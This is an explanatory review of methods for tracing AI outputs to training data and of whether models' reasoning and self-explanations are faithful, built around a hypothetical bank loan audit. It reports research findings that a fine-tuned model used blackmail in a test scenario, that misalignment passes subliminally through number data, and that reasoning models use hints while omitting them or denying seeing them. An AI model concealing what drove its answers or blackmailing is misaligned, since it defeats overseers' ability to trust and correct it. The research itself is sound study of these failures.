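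Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models used what they read. They took a number in the model's answer, such as a date, replaced it with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages; if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. Across six models with up to 14 billion weights, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory. The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims from memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages.

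These rates depend heavily on how far the false date is from the true one. For one model, the share from memory was 4.6% when the date was off by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200 years, perhaps because the passages became less believable. The test covers only claims that contain a number.

Abbas and colleagues found that software for checking whether a passage supports a claim was no better than chance at detecting claims that a model had made from memory. Better software could have done better on this test, because the edited passages contradicted those claims. But in ordinary use the passages and the model's memory often agree, and then even a perfect check for support couldn't show which one the model used.

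A model can also retrieve evidence and largely ignore it. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical system whose training rewarded only correct answers. Replacing the evidence it retrieved with irrelevant text lowered its accuracy by only 5.2 percentage points, from 74.6% to 69.4%. The same change lowered accuracy by 16.6 points in a version that was also rewarded for using evidence faithfully.

Abbas and colleagues argue that deleting a passage from the input is less informative than editing it, because the model may produce the same answer from another passage or from memory. The auditor could change the diagnosis in the hospital file to a finding of good health instead of deleting the file. A consistent change in the rating would show that it depended on what the file said, regardless of what the model cited.

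### Steerling

Some developers have tried to make tracing part of the model itself. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Just before the model scores each possible next word, an extra layer splits its internal state into labelled concepts, concepts that the model learned without labels, and a remainder. The score for a word is then an exact sum:

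score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

Suppose a loan model with this design gives the word "poor" a score of 5.0, of which 1.2 comes from a concept labelled "illness". The auditor could prove that this concept raised the score. The sum wouldn't show what activated the concept or which training documents the model learned it from. The label might also be inaccurate, because it comes from another model that annotated the training text.

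Steerling also offers training data attribution, but does this through a similarity search. A separate model converted about 11 billion chunks of training text into lists of 1,024 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. To trace an output, the software averages Steerling's internal state over a chunk of the output, uses a small neural network to convert the average into the same kind of list, and retrieves the closest training chunks. Madsen and colleagues write that the similarity scores do not derive from Steerling's own computation, and call the method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

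In a test of the index, searches for chunks it already contained returned the right chunk in the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works, but it doesn't measure influence. If the search returned a medical record, the auditor would learn that the record was in the indexed training data and that its content was similar to the output, but not whether the rating depended on the record. A match in OLMoTrace provides much the same evidence, though this search can also find text with different wording.

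### Prototype language models

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, connect predictions to training data more closely. Their design, PRISM, has a bank of prototypes, which are patterns that the model learns during training. At each word, the model compares its internal state with every prototype and keeps only the most similar ones, such as the top 32 of 16,384. Each prototype has a fixed score for every word in the vocabulary, and the model adds these up:

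score for a word = remainder + sum of (similarity × prototype's score for the word)

For the prompt "it can be fixed with a little", one prototype mainly supports "bit", another supports "help", and a third supports "love" and "care". Training pulls each prototype towards the internal states that training passages produce, so users can look up the passages closest to a prototype to see what kind of text it represents.

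Ley and colleagues have good evidence that prototypes affect outputs. When they suppressed 86 prototypes associated with sexual content while the model was writing, the average rating for such content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, with almost no change in text quality. The design also reduces ability only slightly, if at all. Models with up to 1.6 billion weights matched ordinary models or scored within 2.5 percentage points of them on average.

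The evidence linking prototypes to particular documents is weaker. A passage may be close to a finished prototype without having done much to shape it. Ley and colleagues also calculated influence scores using only the prototypes, which was 470 times faster than EK-FAC. But they judged these scores by how much the rankings overlapped with EK-FAC's on a small model trained on children's stories, not by retraining. EK-FAC's mixed record on planted examples makes that overlap weak evidence. The scores also treat the rest of the network as fixed, so they miss any effect a document had on which prototypes become active. Ley and colleagues call retraining studies an important next step.

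If the bank had used PRISM, the auditor could suppress a prototype related to illness and see whether the rating changed. A change would show that the rating depended on the prototype, but not that it depended on the hospital records. The prototype might also represent medical articles that the bank was free to use, and suppressing it would remove their contribution too. To separate the effect of the records from that of the articles, the bank would still have to retrain the model without the records.

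## Outputs that cannot be traced to any single source

Some models, unlike PRISM, assign parts of the model to particular sources of data, so switching those parts off removes one source exactly. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, built such image generators and measured how much a generated picture changes when any one source is missing. With enough training data, the picture often hardly changes, so some outputs may have no single source for an attribution method to find.

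### The diffusion ensemble

A diffusion model learns by predicting what a picture looked like before software added random noise to it. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. An ordinary diffusion model is a single network trained on all the pictures, so the only exact way to remove one artist's influence is to retrain it without that artist's pictures.

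A diffusion ensemble consists of several networks, each trained separately on a different but overlapping part of the data. At each step, the ensemble averages the networks' predictions. To remove an artist's influence, Dai and Gifford switch off every network trained on the artist's work and average the rest, a procedure they call ablation. The removal is exact because the remaining networks were never trained on that work, whereas influence functions can only approximate the effect of removal.

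The hard part is removing one artist without losing others. Each artist gets a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s with one digit per component, where 1 means that the component trains on that artist's work. Every codeword has the same number of 1s. Four components with two 1s per codeword are enough for six artists:

| Artist | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 | After removing A |
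|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Gone |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Still in 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Still in 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Still in 3 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Still in 4 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Still in 3 and 4 |

Removing A switches off components 1 and 2. Everyone else still has at least one active component, because two different codewords with the same number of 1s cannot have all their 1s in the same positions. The number of codewords grows quickly with the number of components. Twelve components with six 1s per codeword give 12!/(6! × 6!) = 924 codewords, enough in principle for a collection by 744 artists, whereas 11 components would give only 462. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, used 24 components for that collection, whereas retraining would have required 744 new models.

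Ablation changes how much the other artists count. In the table, half of the full ensemble was trained on F's work, but all of what remains after removing A was. The ablated ensemble therefore differs slightly from one trained without A from the start. This side effect should mostly make pictures change more, so it probably doesn't explain why some stay the same.

### Attribution decay

For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford removed every unit of data in turn and generated the picture again from the same starting noise. They then calculated:

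counterfactual radius = largest distance between the original picture and any version generated with one unit removed

If removing three artists in turn changes a picture by 2, 3 and 9, its radius is 9, the largest of these changes. A small radius means that no single unit made much difference. Distance was measured both pixel by pixel and with OpenCLIP, a network that compares what pictures show.

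Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on subsets of seven public image collections, with 256 to 162,770 pictures each. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, which they call attribution decay. The radius roughly followed an inverse power law, in which each tenfold increase in data divides it by the same factor. The fit was good for pixel distance (R² = 0.85) and looser for OpenCLIP (R² = 0.59).

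The unit was a single picture in 16 of the ensembles, all the pictures of one person in six, and all the pictures by one artist in two. For all three kinds of unit, the radius was significantly smaller for the largest training set than for the smallest. The evidence is weakest for artists, because it compares only two ensembles. One was trained on 1,336 pictures of faces in works of art and the other on 50,000 artworks of many kinds, so subject matter may explain some of the difference in radius.

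In the 2024 version, the networks for both art collections worked on pictures compressed by a ready-made part of Stable Diffusion, a large image generator. Dai and Gifford note that the data used to train this part may overlap with their own. If it does, ablation can't remove an artist's influence on the compressor. For photographs of people, they also trained a compressor on separate pictures, which avoids the problem.

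A radius of exactly zero is practically impossible when brightness varies continuously, so they trained another ensemble on handwritten digits with only black and white pixels. Of the 3,731 digits it generated, 14 had a radius of zero, meaning that every pixel stayed the same whichever unit they removed. The units were 190 random groups of about 316 digits. Each group had trained only two of the 20 components, so removing it left 18 running, whereas removing a unit from the main ensembles switched off about half. The 14 digits prove that fully unattributable outputs exist, but the rate of 0.4% is weak evidence about other models.

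Dai and Gifford tested several other explanations for the decay:

- **The ensemble design might cause it.** They trained 1,282 conventional models from scratch. These covered a set of 256 digits and a set of 1,024, with one model for each full set and one for each missing digit. The radius still fell.
- **One picture is a smaller share of a larger set.** They divided a collection of digits into 96 groups, so that each removal took out about 1% of the data whatever the total. The radius still fell between 256 and 8,192 digits.
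- **Training repeats each picture more often when the set is small.** They gave ensembles trained on 10,627 and 162,770 photographs of faces the same number of passes through the data, with the same result.

The decay also appeared in models that respond to text prompts or class labels, and with two other measures of similarity.

### Crediting the most similar picture

An obvious way to attribute a generated picture is to credit the training picture it most resembles. Dai and Gifford tested this by removing the credited training picture and generating the output again. If the new output still most resembles the removed picture, they count the credit as false, because the original output didn't depend on that picture.

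Some credits change by chance whatever is removed, so they also remove a unit at random and divide:

false attribution rate = share of credits unchanged after removing the credited unit ÷ share unchanged after removing a random unit

Suppose removing the credited unit leaves 63 of 100 outputs unchanged, and removing a random unit leaves 90 of 100 unchanged. The false attribution rate is then 0.63/0.90 = 0.70. Dividing by 0.90 corrects for chance changes, assuming they are about equally likely whether or not the credit was right.

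The rate rose with the size of the training set. For example, the ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture closest to *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's work changed the picture considerably. The ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated one closest to a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's work left it largely unchanged.

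Even on a small scale, a training image's resemblance to a generated image was a weak guide to its influence. In their 2024 experiments, Dai and Gifford retrained a conventional model without each of 384 images in turn. For every generated image, they compared the eight most similar training images with the eight whose removal had the largest effect. The two lists shared at least one image in 283 of 1,024 cases, compared with 159 expected by chance. Ablation gave a similar figure, 272, which is some evidence that it behaves like retraining.

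"False" has a narrow meaning here, though. In cases of overdetermination, such as two near-identical photographs of the same tower, the test can call both credits false even if the model learned the tower's shape from them. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary for people who license images, notes that ablation removes a file, but the work may survive in reproductions, crops and descriptions elsewhere in the data. A high false attribution rate is good evidence that resemblance doesn't establish dependence on a particular file, but not that the model learned nothing from the work.

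### From 160,000 pictures to a billion

Dai and Gifford conclude that attributing an output to a single unit of training data is "practically impossible" for today's diffusion models. Commercial generators train on up to about a billion pictures, roughly 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble did. The 2024 version of the paper extrapolated its fitted line to 100 million pictures and predicted changes too small to notice.

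That prediction assumes that new data resembles the old. Most of the larger training sets in these experiments just added more of the same, such as more digits or more faces. A collection from the web also adds rare subjects, some with only a dozen pictures each. When a model generates a picture of one of these subjects, those dozen pictures may matter more than the billion others in the collection. Dai and Gifford found that attribution decayed at different rates for digits and for pictures of clothing. Their test of text prompts used only photographs of celebrities, so it can't show what happens when someone asks for a drawing in the style of a little-known illustrator.

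Commercial generators aren't usually built like these ensembles. The ensembles' pictures were about as good as those of conventional models by a standard measure, but averaging many networks may suppress quirks that a single network would pick up from one training picture. The best evidence against this concern comes from the 1,282 conventional models, but none of them learned from more than 1,024 digits.

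A low average radius is also weak evidence about any one disputed output. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that even generators trained on about a billion pictures produce near copies of training pictures, at a rate of around one in a million. People usually dispute an output because it looks like something they made, so disputed outputs are more likely than most to be near copies.

The last step in the argument is the most contentious. In *When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's announcement of the research, Dai argues that if removing any one piece of data leaves an output unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one piece. The bank could say the same about each of its two sources of medical data, even though removing both might change the rating. Dai and Gifford's published claim is more careful, covering only single units and leaving open attribution to larger groups.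 They point out that one could always treat the whole training set as a single unit and attribute everything to it. The useful question is whether any group larger than one artist but smaller than the whole collection avoids the decay.

### GUDA and larger groups

GUDA, which Murata and colleagues developed to attribute pictures to styles and object classes, is a partial answer. Instead of retraining, it uses machine unlearning, a short extra round of training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. This training pushes the model's predictions on pictures from the group being removed towards predictions based on the remaining data, while keeping its predictions on all other pictures as they were.

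To unlearn abstractionism, for instance, the software takes a prompt for an abstract picture, keeps the subject and swaps the description of the style, so that "dynamic forms" might become "sketchy". It then trains a copy of the model to respond to the original prompt as the full model responds to the altered one. The group's score for a generated picture is

score = how well the full model explains the picture − how well the copy explains it

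where "explains" refers to a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the picture. Murata and colleagues checked how often GUDA picked the same top group as actual retraining:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 10 object classes | 16 artistic styles |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 45.6% |
| Average similarity to the group's pictures | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 6% |

On CIFAR-10, GUDA took about two hours, while retraining took 208 hours. DAS, a gradient method, did almost as well as GUDA, at 71.6%, but took 35 hours. TRAK scored 11.8%, barely better than guessing. GUDA was much less reliable below first place, and its full rankings had a correlation of only about 0.25 with those from retraining.

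These results are compatible with attribution decay. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the data, far more than any artist contributes to a large collection. Some group will rank first even when every group's effect is tiny, so finding the top group doesn't show that removing it would visibly change the picture. The style comparisons also all started from a pretrained generator that may already have been able to produce the styles.

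### Does the decay occur in language models?

MIT calls it an open question whether the decay also occurs in other kinds of model. Dai and Gifford suspect that it does. They think the decay occurs because the features that shape an output are spread across many parts of the training data, so the rest can make up for any missing part. This redundancy is a property of the data, so other kinds of model should show the same effect. Their conjecture could be tested by deleting duplicates, which usually reduces memorisation and, if they are right, should make outputs easier to attribute.

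Some evidence from language models fits the conjecture. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind, looks at supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on prompts paired with answers. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, with answers written by another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting model often expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and it used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both tendencies largely disappeared when the answers came instead from the data used to fine-tune the OLMo models.

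The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. For the confusion about dates, they picked the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail the 540 where an answer involved role-play. They treated each set in two ways:

| Change to the selected prompts | Gemini's answers to all other prompts | Effect on the tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them from the training data | Kept | Almost none |
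| Keep them, with the OLMo answers | Kept | Removed it |

The selected examples, about 7% of the data, were also enough on their own to produce the confusion about dates. It appeared when only those prompts had Gemini's answers and all the others had OLMo's. But removing those examples barely reduced the confusion, because Gemini's other answers still produced it.

This goes further than attribution decay, since here a whole group of examples chosen for its relevance could be removed without much effect. Google DeepMind concludes that methods based on removing a little data are poorly suited to behaviour that any large enough subset would cause. Replacement is a stronger test because it gives the model examples of different behaviour, but it does not show the effect of removal. If the bank reversed the outcomes in its suspect loan files and the rating changed, an auditor would know that the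 files could influence the rating, but not what the rating would have been without them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Redundancy makes a source hard to pick out from others that look relevant, but in subliminal learning the source doesn't look relevant at all. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only plain numbers in the right format and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher that hadn't been told to prefer owls had no similar effect.

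More worrying traits passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on insecure computer code to produce emergent misalignment, then removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. In another test, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded any that were wrong or looked suspicious. A student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with under 1% for controls.

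The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or closely matched models. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why. Take a simplified case in which a small training step moves the teacher's weights by Δ. On some unrelated input, such as a request for numbers, the teacher's output changes by about g · Δ, where g is the gradient of that output. A student with the same starting weights, trained to match the new output, moves by a positive multiple of (g · Δ) × g. Comparing the direction of the two movements gives

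Δ · [(g · Δ) × g] = (g · Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input moves the student partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because its gradients are different.

Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the Gemini results, since Google DeepMind reports that the two Gemini models had different starting weights. But it is still a problem for anyone who investigates a model by reading its training data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* points out that standard audits of that data would miss the signal. Keyword and similarity searches should fail too, because lists of numbers don't resemble a preference for owls. Removing all the numbers and retraining would reveal the effect, but only an auditor who already suspected the numbers would think to try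 this.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* finds that, in two open models, the student learns an adjustment to its internal activity that closely matches the one the instruction produces in the teacher. Detecting this adjustment could help reveal the trait to an auditor, but would not identify the data that carried it.

Suppose the bank trained one model on medical records, used it to write thousands of artificial loan files, and trained the final model on those files. The final training data would contain no medical records, and perhaps nothing that looked medical, but the earlier model's tendency to give lower ratings to people who buy certain medicines might still carry over to the final model. Nobody has shown this for loan ratings, but the possibility is a good reason to ask which model generated any artificial data and what that model was trained on.

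### FlexOlmo

FlexOlmo, a language model design from the Allen Institute for AI, applies the idea of removable components to text. It is a mixture of experts, a network with several blocks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each one contributes to the next word. Every data owner starts from the same public model and trains an expert on its own data without sharing it. The developers then combine the experts into one model. If an owner later withdraws, the developers remove its expert, and the rest of the model keeps working without retraining.

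In a diffusion ensemble, many sources share each component. FlexOlmo instead gives each data owner a separate expert, so removing one owner leaves the others' experts intact. But the number of experts grows with the number of owners. 744 artists would need 744 experts, while a diffusion ensemble could use 12 components. FlexOlmo therefore suits a few large contributors, such as hospitals or publishers, better than thousands of individuals.

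If the bank had trained a separate expert on its medical column, an auditor could run the loan model with and without that expert in minutes. Leaving the expert out would remove the influence of the bank's copy exactly, but not the influence of a leaked hospital database in the public model's training data. If the rating didn't change, the auditor would still have to find out whether the public model had learned the same thing from that database.

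## What a model can say about its own reasons and sources

Most language models have no expert that an auditor could switch off, and retraining one without the suspect data is usually too expensive. Asking the model to explain itself costs almost nothing. The auditor could get three kinds of text in return:

- Written reasoning comes before the answer. Researchers call it a chain of thought, and they train "reasoning models" to write long ones. The model reads this text while producing the answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer.
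- An explanation given afterwards responds to a question such as "Why is this applicant a poor risk?" The rating already exists by then, so the explanation may describe what produced it but can't have helped to produce it.
- A source claim names training data, as in "This rating reflects patterns in hospital records." It concerns events during training, which ended before the model received the application.

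Some older programs, such as the 1970s medical system MYCIN, applied written rules, so they could justify a recommendation by listing the rules they had used. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that self-explanation by language models continues that work. The aim is similar, but a language model has no such list to print. It produces an explanation as it produces any other text, by predicting likely words.

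### Testing explanations with hints

To test whether an explanation is faithful to what produced the output, researchers change something in the input, see whether the output changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the change. An auditor could do this with the loan model:

1. Run the model on an applicant's file and record the rating.
2. Add a line to the file, such as "A senior colleague considers this applicant a poor risk", and run the model again.
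3. If the rating has changed to "poor risk", check whether the reasons mention the colleague.

If the reasons cite only irregular income, they have left out something that made a difference.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues popularized this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

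Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on reasoning models, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in the reasoning only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of completeness. They also found that reinforcement learning could make a model exploit hints more often, even though the hints appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where a reasoning model used a hint but wrote that it saw none.

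Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint in the text moved the answer to the suggested option. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging reliance on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

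A second measurement gave a higher overall rate of 82.6%. It searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. For some hints, the two measurements were very far apart:

| What the hint claimed | Claude as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
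| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. One likely reason is that the phrase search counts any mention, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The phrase search would count reasoning that mentions the professor, sets the opinion aside and then reaches the same answer another way, but the judge might not.

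Results from different studies are also hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the 39% it scored in an earlier study, but this doesn't show that the model improved, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the version of the model may have changed. None of these figures covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

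### What readers of the final answer miss

The bank's staff would normally see only the rating and a sentence or two of reasons, and the hint tests suggest that these leave out much of what the model's reasoning contains. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer of an open-weight reasoning model. In 55.4% of them, only the reasoning mentioned the hint. In 0.5% only the final answer did, and in 11.8% neither did. Someone who read only the final answers would have seen no mention of the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

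The final answer to a multiple-choice question is often short, so it may omit the hint along with most of the other reasoning. This is a simpler explanation than the concealment the title suggests. An auditor should still ask the bank for the model's reasoning as well as its stated reasons.

The bank may not have the full text of the model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers summaries instead, and some of Anthropic's models omit the reasoning by default. Even the full text is becoming a less complete record, because recent models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

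### Limits of the hint test, and some alternatives

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. Every explanation leaves something out. A hint might lead a model to examine one option more closely, and the reasoning might then accurately describe the argument that settled the question. This is a fair defence, but if the missing factor is a hospital file that the bank had no right to use, an accurate account of everything else would still mislead the auditor.

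Some of the changes attributed to hints in these tests may also have happened without them. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so he couldn't measure how often a model would have switched to the suggested answer anyway. He reduced this problem by setting the models to choose their most likely words.

Lanham and colleagues tested faithfulness by cutting the model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes in it, then checking whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach that answer. Young reports that the results varied a good deal from task to task.

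A researcher can test an explanation given after the answer by asking the model for a small edit to the input that would change its answer, then making the edit and running the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies this test to ten open-weight models and also measures how small the edits are and how well they match the words that people marked as important. If the loan model wrote that one fewer missed payment would have earned a better rating, the auditor could check this in seconds.

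Planted hints are also unusual, so the failures they reveal might be rare in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on normal questions. For example, a model might argue that X is larger than Y when asked "Is X larger than Y?", but argue the opposite when asked "Is Y larger than X?" At least one of those arguments is probably a rationalisation. The rate of such contradictions was as high as 13% for one commercial model and far lower for reasoning models. These results are more encouraging than those of the hint tests, but a bias that always pushes in the same direction, such as a lower rating for everyone who buys a certain medicine, may not produce contradictions.

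### How Claude explains 36 + 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with the computation inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into units that respond to recognisable things, such as a number ending in 6, and traced which units fed into which.

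Researchers found that the model added the numbers along two parallel paths. One estimated the total at roughly 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer must end in 5. Together these gave 95.

When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. That method also gives 95, so nobody could tell from the answer alone that the model had computed it differently.

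Anthropic proposes that the model learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, and separately learned to calculate them through whatever changes to its weights made its predictions more accurate. Ordinary training has no step that compares the explanation with the calculation. A loan model trained on officers' notes could likewise learn to write the reasons that loan officers usually give, regardless of how it calculated its ratings.

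Explanations don't always fail in this way. When Claude wrote out the steps for finding the square root of 0.64, the researchers found an internal step for the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

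The missing cosine calculation is weaker evidence than the addition example. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, so the researchers could have missed the calculation. In the addition example, they found a mechanism that accounts for the answer and differs from the one the model described.

### Why models can't simply report their sources

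None of these tests changes the training data. A model could therefore pass all of them and still make false claims about its sources. There is also a general argument that a model cannot report its sources at all:

1. Training changes the weights without recording which examples caused each change.
2. When a model answers, it has only its weights and its input to work with. It has no access to the training run or its logs.
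3. So if the model names the training data behind an answer, it must be inferring the source from content, meaning the subject of the answer and whatever it has learned about where such material usually comes from.

Suppose the auditor asks the loan model where it learned that people who buy certain medicines often miss payments, and it writes "medical and financial research". Someone who had never seen the training data could have guessed the same, and might be right. Many published texts describe what language models train on, so a model that names Wikipedia as a source will often be correct without any record of having trained on it.

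The conclusion is about how the model arrives at a claim about its sources, and doesn't settle how accurate that claim is. There are also serious objections to each step of the argument, from research on training models to cite, describe or explain themselves.

### Teaching a model where its facts came from

The first premise describes standard training, but developers can change what the model learns. Documents often come with labels, such as a byline or a hospital's letterhead, which a model can learn along with the rest of the text. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) made this systematic by giving every document an identifier.

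They wrote 100,000 artificial documents with facts about invented people, such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams." The identifier for that document was "bro-goo-aus-joh", from the surnames of the people in it. They then:

1. continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on all the documents with their identifiers;
2. fine-tuned it on questions about half the documents, with answers that cited the right identifier;
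3. asked it about the other half, for which it had never seen an example of a citation.

In the best version, the model answered 88.8% of these questions correctly, and its first-choice citation was right for 47.3% of the correct answers. The surnames might have helped, but the figure was still 39.8% with random eight-digit identifiers. Guessing among so many documents would almost never succeed.

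Placing the identifier once, at the start or end of a document, worked poorly, perhaps because the model associated it with the whole text rather than with each fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better, but increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another method, which added less text, was to place the identifier once at the end and teach the model to write out the rest of the document before citing it. The model also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order.

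So a model can learn to name its sources, at least on a small scale. But each fact in this experiment appeared in only one document, apart from the reordered copies, so the document that supported an answer was also the one the model had learned it from. On the web, thousands of documents may state the same fact, and a model could cite one that supports its answer even if removing that document from training would not have changed the answer.

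The model also learns an identifier the way it learns any other content. If someone had labelled the bank's hospital files as public health statistics, the model would have learned to cite public health statistics. Its citations can be no more reliable than the labels, and the bank had a reason to mislabel the files.

### Models that describe their own tendencies

The second premise also needs some qualification, because a model can describe effects of training that no training document described. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two gambles. The fine-tuned models could describe the behaviour even though the examples didn't. A model trained on risky choices described itself as inclined to take risks, and one trained to write insecure code wrote that its code was insecure.

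This could be very useful to the auditor. If the auditor asked how the loan model treats applicants who buy certain medicines, the model's answer might be that it tends to rate them lower, even though nobody had put that rule into words. But that answer would only describe what the model learned to do. Many different datasets could have taught it the same thing, so the answer wouldn't show whether the tendency came from hospital records or from ordinary repayment histories.

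A larger claim is that models have privileged access to themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines this as the hypothesis that a model, when questioned in the right way, can use internal information that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations. The models predicted their own behaviour more accurately than other models trained on the same records of it, and their predictions changed when further training changed the behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues later fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to the factors in a decision, and found that the models could report those weights accurately.

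There is also substantial evidence against introspection in models. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any judgement an outsider could make with the same amount of computation or less. They tested models on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and found that models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for grammar, in which models' judgements of sentences matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. The paper calls the evidence as a whole mixed.

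Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct test in 2025. He injected the pattern of internal activity for a concept into Claude and asked whether it detected an injected thought. When he injected the pattern for text in capitals, Claude could report an "overly intense, high-volume concept". It detected some injections and rarely reported one that hadn't happened.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could pass this test by merely detecting that something was unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they didn't alter its internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often reported an injection in this condition too. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably tell the cases apart.

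Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity. A simple classifier that used only the input words did just as well. When they removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the text, the accuracy of one of the models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B, fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. They conclude that these experiments fail to establish that models can introspect, but leave open whether they can.

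This dispute matters less to an auditor than it seems. Even perfect introspection would reveal only what is in the model now, and each weight keeps only the total of many small changes. Better introspection could therefore help a model describe what it learned, but not identify the sources.

### Training models to give better explanations

The third step says that source claims are inferences, but inferences can become accurate with training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used outside measurements as the correct answers for explanations. In one experiment they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", removed the hint and recorded any change in the answer. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict the result, and scored its predictions on new questions:

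| Model making the prediction | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain Qwen3-8B | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself | 83.4% |

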